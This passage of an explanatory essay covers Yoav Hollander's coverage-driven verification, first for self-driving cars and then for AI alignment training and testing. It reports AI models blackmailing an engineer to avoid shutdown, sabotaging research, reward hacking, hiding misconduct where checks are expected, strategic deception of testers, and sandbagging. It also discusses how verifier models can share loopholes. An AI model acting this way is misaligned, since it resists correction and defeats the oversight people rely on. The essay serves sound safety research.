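Outside simulation, a written check may still depend on machine learning. A simulator provides the exact position of every car, but on a test track, Hollander noted, engineers probably need a learned system to work out what happened from cameras and other sensors. If that system misjudges a distance, even a correct collision rule will give the wrong result.

### Turning examples into rules

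Hollander's argument shows that some written rules will remain, but not how many. He proposed starting with rules for the clear cases, such as "don't collide with the car you are overtaking, except in very weird cases", and treating everything else as a grey area. Engineers would run many random overtakes and use machine learning to find groups of similar runs and suspicious regions. People would then write rules for these groups, shrinking the grey area, and the process would repeat. By about 2024 he expected some of the grey area to remain. A rule such as "be considerate to pedestrians" has clear cases, where breaking it is an error, and vaguer ones, where the checker should perhaps only issue a warning.

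In an October 2017 Foretellix post, *Using program induction for verification*, Hollander described a technique that might produce the draft rules. Program induction searches for the simplest program that matches a set of observations. Svetlin Penkov and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, of the University of Edinburgh and the driving company FiveAI, did this with much the same mathematics that trains a neural network, but the result was a short formula built from terms that people had chosen.

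They applied the method to a network that had learned to play Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle up and down to meet a ball. Hollander gives the result as

next_move = 86 × ball_y − 0.85 × agent_y,

where ball_y is the height of the ball and agent_y that of the paddle. The 86 is probably a misprint for 0.86. With two nearly equal coefficients the formula has an obvious meaning, which is to move the paddle towards the ball, and to move it further when the gap is larger. With 86, the paddle's own position would hardly matter.

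Hollander then imagined feeding such a system recordings of cars at a traffic circle, together with terms such as "car already in the circle", "wait" and "go". It might return a model, M1, in which a driver waits if a car in the circle is close and otherwise goes. Engineers could turn M1 into a scenario and vary how close the other car is. If some later recordings did not fit M1, the system would produce M2, which adds the rule that all cars give way to a police car with its siren on. The engineers would then have a warning that something unusual had happened and a readable description of it, which they could combine with other conditions such as rain or a flat tyre.

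The result depends on the terms people supply. Without a term for a siren or a police car, the system could not write M2 in this form. An induced rule also describes what drivers do, which may differ from what they should do. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, the program will include this as normal behaviour, and a person will have to remove it.

A more basic limit Hollander identified is that program induction may be unable to distinguish "never happens" from "happens very rarely". Suppose that in 10,000 recordings no car reverses inside the circle. By a standard statistical estimate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean many cases a day in a large city. Coverage-driven testing deliberately produces rare events, so engineers need to know which ones are possible. If they exclude reversing cars, they may miss a fatal bug, and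 if they include impossible events, they spend time on failures that will never occur. More recordings lower the upper bound on the rate but never bring it to zero, so somebody has to decide using other knowledge, such as the fact that cars have a reverse gear.

Hollander judged in 2017 that the technique was not ready for serious use.

### Explanations that may not be true

A readable account of how the car's own network works would also help testers by partly making up for a learned component's lack of source code. In the August 2016 Foretellix post, Hollander welcomed a new research programme on explainable AI from DARPA, the US defence research agency. He hoped that testers could use explanations to measure coverage, check behaviour and debug failures.

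He also saw a problem with one of the early systems, which labelled photographs of wild birds and gave reasons, for example that a bird was a Laysan albatross because of its "large wingspan, hooked yellow beak, and white belly". As Hollander understood it, the reasons came from a separate learned component trained on human-written descriptions. The classifier might have recognised the albatross from the water behind it, but the explanation could never mention this because the writers had been told to ignore the background. Hollander called such reasons "pseudo-explanations".

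Hollander still thought the explanations would help verification, even if they could mislead someone who needed to know why a system made a critical decision. How much they help depends on the task. Testers measuring coverage need an accurate description of the scene. If a separate network outputs "person approaching from the left", they can count that situation as tested whether or not the driving network used the same concept. Debugging a failure requires a description of what the driving network actually did, and a false one may lead testers to repair the wrong thing. Hollander suggested measuring how well the explanations predict the system's decisions and, when they predict poorly, asking people to guess the missing term. For the albatross, someone might propose "the bird is over water".

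Faithful explanation is still an unsolved problem in 2026. Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text can omit what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Hollander similarly cautions in his 2025 slides that the human-readable outputs developers add to end-to-end driving systems "are suspect".

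### AI as the verifier's assistant

In a September 2016 Foretellix post, Hollander answered "mostly no" to the question of whether machine learning could verify machine learning. In the comments he called the idea "mostly a side show", partly because a learned verification system is hard to understand. He expected machine learning to help with particular jobs, such as grouping failures that have the same cause or generating realistic camera images, but he doubted that it could invent situations entirely outside the training data, such as an approaching tsunami.

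AI has a much larger part in the 2025 slides. It helps engineers write scenarios in a readable formal language and finds hard-to-define events, such as "pedestrian hesitates", in recordings. It can also help generalise a bug to related hazards, which comes close to the tsunami problem. Foretellix also uses AI to compare old tests with a plain-language statement of their purpose. For example, a test of how the car reacts when another vehicle cuts in may still pass after the car's behaviour has changed, but only because the other vehicle now arrives too late to get in the way.

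These uses fit the 2017 argument if people still read and approve the result. Hollander writes in his slides that engineers should store the scenarios, not the prompts that produced them. Around 2024 he also wanted AI assistants to keep a detailed log and make every decision reversible, and he thought an assistant that was right more than 80% of the time would be extremely useful. In 2017 he expected people to supply the rules, but he now accepts AI drafting them as long as people can read them. If an assistant drafts 10,000 scenarios and checks, few teams will read each one closely.

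*The Road to Safety*, an undated Foretellix post, compares AI that checks its own work to a student grading their own exam. The comparison supports using a different examiner, but it does not by itself show that the examiner must be a set of written rules. Hollander addressed that question in August 2026, in the Foretellix post on frontier language models, where he advised keeping the builder and the verifier as independent as possible. If the checking model shares weights or ancestry with the model it checks, both may settle on the same loophole without communicating, or at least fail in the same cases.

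Suppose a car behaves badly in 20 of 1,000 runs. A checker that misses 10% of bad runs at random will miss about two. If half of the bad runs come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares with the car, it will miss those ten and about one of the other ten. The checker's average score on unrelated tests would not reveal this.

Hollander recommends using models from different lineages and paraphrasing material before the verifier sees it. Both should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may still miss the same faults. In 2016, writing about cars that rely on two redundant components, he warned that independence is very hard to verify. He suggested running the system for a long time to see whether events in the two components were correlated, or injecting noise to see whether it appeared in both. Engineers could test a pair of models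 similarly, by planting known faults and comparing which ones each model misses.

A written collision check shares no weights with the car's model, and this independence is a stronger argument for written rules than regulators' preferences. The checks are less independent if the model that helped build the system also drafts them. A reviewer can correct a bad check but may not notice a missing one.

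## Applying coverage-driven verification to AI alignment

A verification environment can supply training data as well as tests. In a 2015 Foretellix post on autonomous systems, Hollander pointed out that supervised learning needs many situations, each paired with a right answer. The environment already generates situations, and its checks supply at least part of the answers. Engineers could therefore use it to add rare and dangerous cases to the training data.

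By October 2025 Hollander was calling training a "continuation" of verification. If a simulated car reacts badly when others cut in, engineers collect or generate more cut-ins, by day and by night, on straight and curved roads, then train the car on them and test it again. In the earlier post on AI and abstractions, Foretellix said that waiting for each bug to appear is inefficient, so engineers should also list difficult areas in advance and train on them. The company has a commercial interest in this idea. Foretellix (2025) announced that it was connecting its testing tools and synthetic data generator to NVIDIA's end-to-end driving platform.

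Hollander has since applied the idea to alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. In the "V&V method" (for verification and validation), Hollander (2025) proposed asking a very capable AI to build and verify a limited machine for a task instead of doing the task itself. Every new version of the machine would have to pass verification again. In his 2026 posts, he asks the narrower question of whether developers can use coverage to train and test today's models better.

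### What Anthropic found

Hollander started from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had shown in 2025 that models from many developers sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In the report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in three staged dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

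The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant declined the harmful option, but the failure rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These responses more often explained the assistant's values, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

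Another data set, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act, worked at least as well with much less text. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice brought the rate to about 1%, while about 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas were needed to reach the same rate. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

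Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but only on tasks meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack (earn reward in ways its developers did not intend) if the training tasks encourage it. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company later had incidents of its own and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the models were learning from it.

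A shorter public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on dilemmas similar to the test. In situations unlike those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

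The experiments support giving reasons, whether in documents or in conversations. Hollander summarises the lesson as documents and stories succeeding while demonstrations of good behaviour "barely helped", but the advice transcripts are also demonstrations, with reasons attached, and they produced a larger proportional drop.

### A coverage map for alignment

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot train on every situation in which Claude might misbehave. In Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment*, Hollander grants that Anthropic already varies its training documents and tests the model on unfamiliar situations. He would add an explicit coverage map to guide both the training and the tests.

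Hollander's hard case is an "AI CEO", an imagined model that is trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks and then runs a company. He takes the example from Evan Hubinger, who worked on the Anthropic report and argued that such training will tend to produce misaligned models. Running a business well involves withholding information and managing what others believe, which is already close to misbehaviour.

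Developers would first choose which dimensions to vary. Hollander suggests the type of temptation, the model's state of knowledge, complicating factors, the model's role, the severity of the case and the constitutional principle at stake. If each had four values, there would be 4^6 = 4,096 full combinations. Hollander would start with pairs of dimensions, which gives 15 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 240 buckets. The remaining dimensions vary at random, so every run counts towards 15 buckets, one for each pair, and 1,000 runs would visit each bucket about 62 times on average.

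Pairs can also reveal a fault that depends on three values. Suppose the model breaks the law in half of the runs that combine a profit motive, the role of chief executive and a rule change halfway through. About 16 of the 1,000 runs would have this combination, and about eight of those would fail. Each of the three pairwise buckets involved would have a failure rate of about 13%, and developers could split those buckets to find the cause.

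With the map in place, the work proceeds as follows:

1. Write a few training stories for each bucket and train the model on them.
2. Test the model and assign every result to its buckets.
3. Where the model fails, train it on the wider area around the failures and test again.
4. Put the model through long-horizon reinforcement learning, then test every bucket again.
5. Repair the buckets that still fail. Hollander calls it an open question whether this is possible at such a late stage. If it isn't, return to the snapshot saved before the reinforcement learning, repair that and repeat the learning.
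6. Decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

Hollander gives illustrative figures for what the test results might look like. Coverage here means the number of runs relative to the number expected.

| Model's role | Type of temptation | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI CEO | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |

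The AI CEO has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest tests. If the developers had planned 1,000 runs per bucket, they would have completed 230 for the AI CEO, and a rate near 0.5% would mean one failure. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then reach about 2.4%. For the AI assistant, 11 failures in 1,000 runs would give an interval from about 0.5% to 2.0%. The developers can't conclude from these results that the AI CEO is safer, so they should run more tests before they trust its low failure rate.

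Suppose one run shows the AI CEO fixing prices with a competitor. Hollander would vary the details of that run to find out whether the failure was a fluke and how far the problem extends. If the map already had a bucket for price-fixing, the failure is an implementation bug, because the model had too little training on such cases. If nobody had thought of price-fixing, the failure is a spec bug, and the developers must first add the bucket and a check.

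Training on a failing bucket could remove the visible failures and leave the underlying problem. After Anthropic trained a model on staged dilemmas, the model failed less often in similar tests but did no better in a broader automated audit. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* (2026), Hollander proposes retesting with random scenarios from the same bucket that were not in the training data. That may not be enough, because Anthropic's narrow improvement also appeared on test scenarios outside the training set. Keeping some whole buckets out of training would be a stricter check.

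The advice data helped without resembling the tests, which also suggests that developers may not need stories for every bucket. The case for testing every bucket is stronger, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) independently supports it. The paper describes a version of GPT-4.1 that earlier training had made broadly misaligned. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave many when its instructions set up a coding context. A single overall score from the standard test would not have shown this.

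### Which misalignment counts as a bug

In *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Foretellix, July 2026), Hollander imagines a medical AI that diagnoses patients, starts treatment and calls a doctor when necessary. He describes six ways it could be misaligned and considers five of them bug-like, meaning testers can find them and developers can fix them, often by improving the specification.

The simplest case is a spec bug. The system marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its reward and the spec doesn't forbid it.

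A wrongly learned rule is harder to notice. Suppose doctors were present mainly for severe cases during training. The system might learn to be careful when a doctor is present rather than when the case is severe. Say the 1,000 training cases consist of 480 severe ones with a doctor, 500 mild ones without, 15 mild ones with a doctor and 5 severe ones without. The wrong rule gives the right answer in 980 of them. A random sample of 200 similar cases would contain, on average, one severe case without a doctor. If testers instead treat severity and the doctor's presence as separate dimensions and run 50 cases of each combination, the wrong rule will fail in all 50 severe cases without a doctor.

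Hollander's next examples depend on what the system knows. It might convince itself that an expensive treatment is medically justified because its reward favours that treatment. It might knowingly cut corners, although its constitution forbids this, because the reward is high enough. Or it might cut corners and hide this only where it expects a check. Testers can often expose such partial hiding with random situations the system had no reason to prepare for, but this fails if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

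Hollander places the sixth kind, strategic deception, outside the bug-like group. The system has a hidden aim that lasts across many sessions. It recognises tests, adapts its behaviour to them and may corrupt the testing tools. A high pass rate is then weak evidence, because the system has influenced the results. Hollander treats a failure as bug-like if tests can still measure it, and he accepts that most of the risk may come from failures they can't measure.

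Reward hacking can fall on either side. In his 2025 slides, Hollander treats its "innocent" form as a spec bug. Examples include a boat in a racing game that went round in loops instead of racing and a robot that faked grasping an object by blocking the camera's view. He compares such systems to human developers who choose a bad solution because they never thought of the problematic case. He claims that repeated automatic penalties for bad shortcuts will often generalise correctly, but offers no experiment to support this.

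Newer models fit that comparison less well. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that these models often reason about how they are evaluated and cheat on purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) also describes reward hacking as getting worse and more sophisticated with scale. Hollander's July scheme includes knowing misconduct among the bug-like cases, but penalising it carries a risk. In a comment under the July post on Foretellix's LessWrong page, he notes that closing off easy reward hacks could favour cheating that is better concealed and depends on whether anyone is watching.

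Hollander argues that removing ordinary bugs would help investigators recognise deception. When testers stop finding new failures, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the tests may no longer be reaching new cases, or the system may be adapting to the tests. He expects deception to develop gradually, so he would test earlier snapshots of the model on pairs of scenarios that differ only in signs of oversight. If the difference in behaviour between the paired scenarios grows from one snapshot to the next, the model may be learning to deceive.

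A commenter objected that the only dimension that matters with a sufficiently capable model is whether the model is being tested, which testers cannot vary within a test. Hollander replied that a model recognises tests from many separate cues, which developers can vary and measure. He conceded that examining snapshots would fail if deception arose all at once through reasoning, or if early versions could already recognise the probe. He has outlined an experiment on this but has not reported running it.

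### Safety, security and good character

Hollander's distinction between safety and security implies that coverage-driven testing is better suited to accidents than to attacks. A car that fails in one of 100,000 ordinary situations has a low accident rate because that situation seldom arises by chance. But an attacker who discovers the situation can create it every time, so the average rate no longer measures the danger.

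Hollander regards a mostly aligned model that fails under unusual pressure as a safety problem, and a model that already works against its developers as a security problem. He classes Anthropic's training as a safety problem, but long-horizon reinforcement learning could turn it into a security problem between two tests. He suggests dividing the reinforcement learning into phases and testing after each, which would catch the change earlier if the tests can still detect it.

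A reader named David questioned whether a company that trains for good character needs the method. He argued that nobody expects chief executives to become more ethical through experience, so repeated coverage cycles seem largely superfluous if the model's character is sound. He made an exception for checking whether reinforcement learning had damaged that character.

Hollander answered that coverage shows where the character training worked and where it didn't, but does not make the model more ethical. He added that relying on character makes coverage more necessary, because "be of good character" does not explicitly address price-fixing or rules that change halfway through a project.

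An Anthropic experiment supports this reply. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Testers who never varied the name would have missed that weakness. But the reply is an argument for using coverage to test character, not evidence that stories written bucket by bucket are a better way to teach it.

### Problems that remain

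Hollander thinks the number of combinations is manageable because testers can sample them. *STELLAR* (2026), a method for testing language-model applications, also replaces full coverage with a search, because its test features have too many combinations to test them all. Hollander worries more about an AI CEO's open-ended list of dimensions. Such an AI could run a restaurant or a chain of vending machines, each with its own strategies and ways to do harm. Developers could verify one kind of business at a time, organise the map by type of harm or sample businesses at random. Hollander calls the open-ended list perhaps the hardest problem and does not claim to have solved it.

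The tests would also be hard to build. Testing an AI CEO would require a simulated world with competitors, regulators and a board, in which months of business pass within minutes. Some checks, such as whether the model hid "too much" from the board, would have no sharp limit.

A capable model may also notice that such a world is artificial. Hollander suggests varying the timing of prompts, the computer environment and other telltale details so that tests resemble real use, but he expects an arms race as models become more perceptive. Realistic tests would not stop a model from deliberately appearing less capable everywhere, since it wouldn't need to spot a test to do so. Measuring ability alongside alignment might help reveal this.

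Even if the method works, somebody has to pay for it. Makers of self-driving cars face investigations and liability after accidents, and Hollander sees no equivalent for AI. He suggests making an identifiable person or company responsible for what an AI agent does, as Singapore's framework does with organisations. The coverage map could then help them show they had taken reasonable care. This might work for a company that deploys an AI CEO, but Hollander admits that the responsible party would be harder to identify in areas such as defence or general research.

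### Rewinding and looking for missing checks

In August 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, Hollander turned the last steps of his method into a "rewind-fix-check loop". Foretellix's post advises developers to return to the last known good snapshot, try a repair, repeat the demanding reinforcement learning and test again. Hollander acknowledges that laboratories already look for failures and retrain. He adds the explicit map, which developers can use to turn one failure into new dimensions, tests and checkers, and a record of what nobody has checked, which they should count as remaining risk.

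One of the incidents had gone unnoticed for months. Hollander attributes this to the lack of a checker for that behaviour, so making the existing checkers stricter would not have helped. He wants developers to estimate how much of a model's possible behaviour no checker covers, but gives no formula. A snapshot counts as good only because it passed the checks available at the time, so if a checker is missing, developers could rewind to a model that already has the fault.

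Repeating the training is also expensive. Hollander suggests shorter training phases and cheap, reversible adjustments for intermediate trials, though he notes that each shortcut has its own problems. He would also reward models for reporting impossible tasks or faulty graders, and let them call a human when every option seems bad. Each confirmed report would lead to a search for similar gaps. Such reports cannot replace the search for missing checkers, because a model can withhold information.

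### Evidence from related tests

Hollander has come closest to applying the method in his post on OpenAI's incidents. He compared the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with its public test suite. The general clause on whose instructions take priority had 47 test prompts. The clause about users who implicitly let a tool's output direct the model had none, although it decided the disputed case. Clauses on side effects and on asking before irreversible actions had none either. OpenAI says it tests agents internally, so the gap may exist only in the public suite. The comparison shows that a coverage map can expose missing tests, but not that adding them would make a model safer.

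Other researchers have built similar tests. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) has 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk and runs every scenario in two contexts, for 2,144 runs per model. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) varies the user's role, the business setting and how much authority the user hands over to find gaps in safety tests of AI agents. Both show that researchers can organise alignment-related tests by dimension, but neither tests Hollander's proposal to use the same map for training.

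Yoav Hollander called the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result" and wrote that nobody seemed to be trying it. In mid-November 2026 the August post was still the newest on the Foretellix blog, and no post in the series reports a training experiment. For a fair trial, researchers would train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one with stories chosen from a coverage map and the other with equally varied stories chosen without one. They would then give both the same long-horizon reinforcement learning and compare them on coverage buckets that neither had seen in training.
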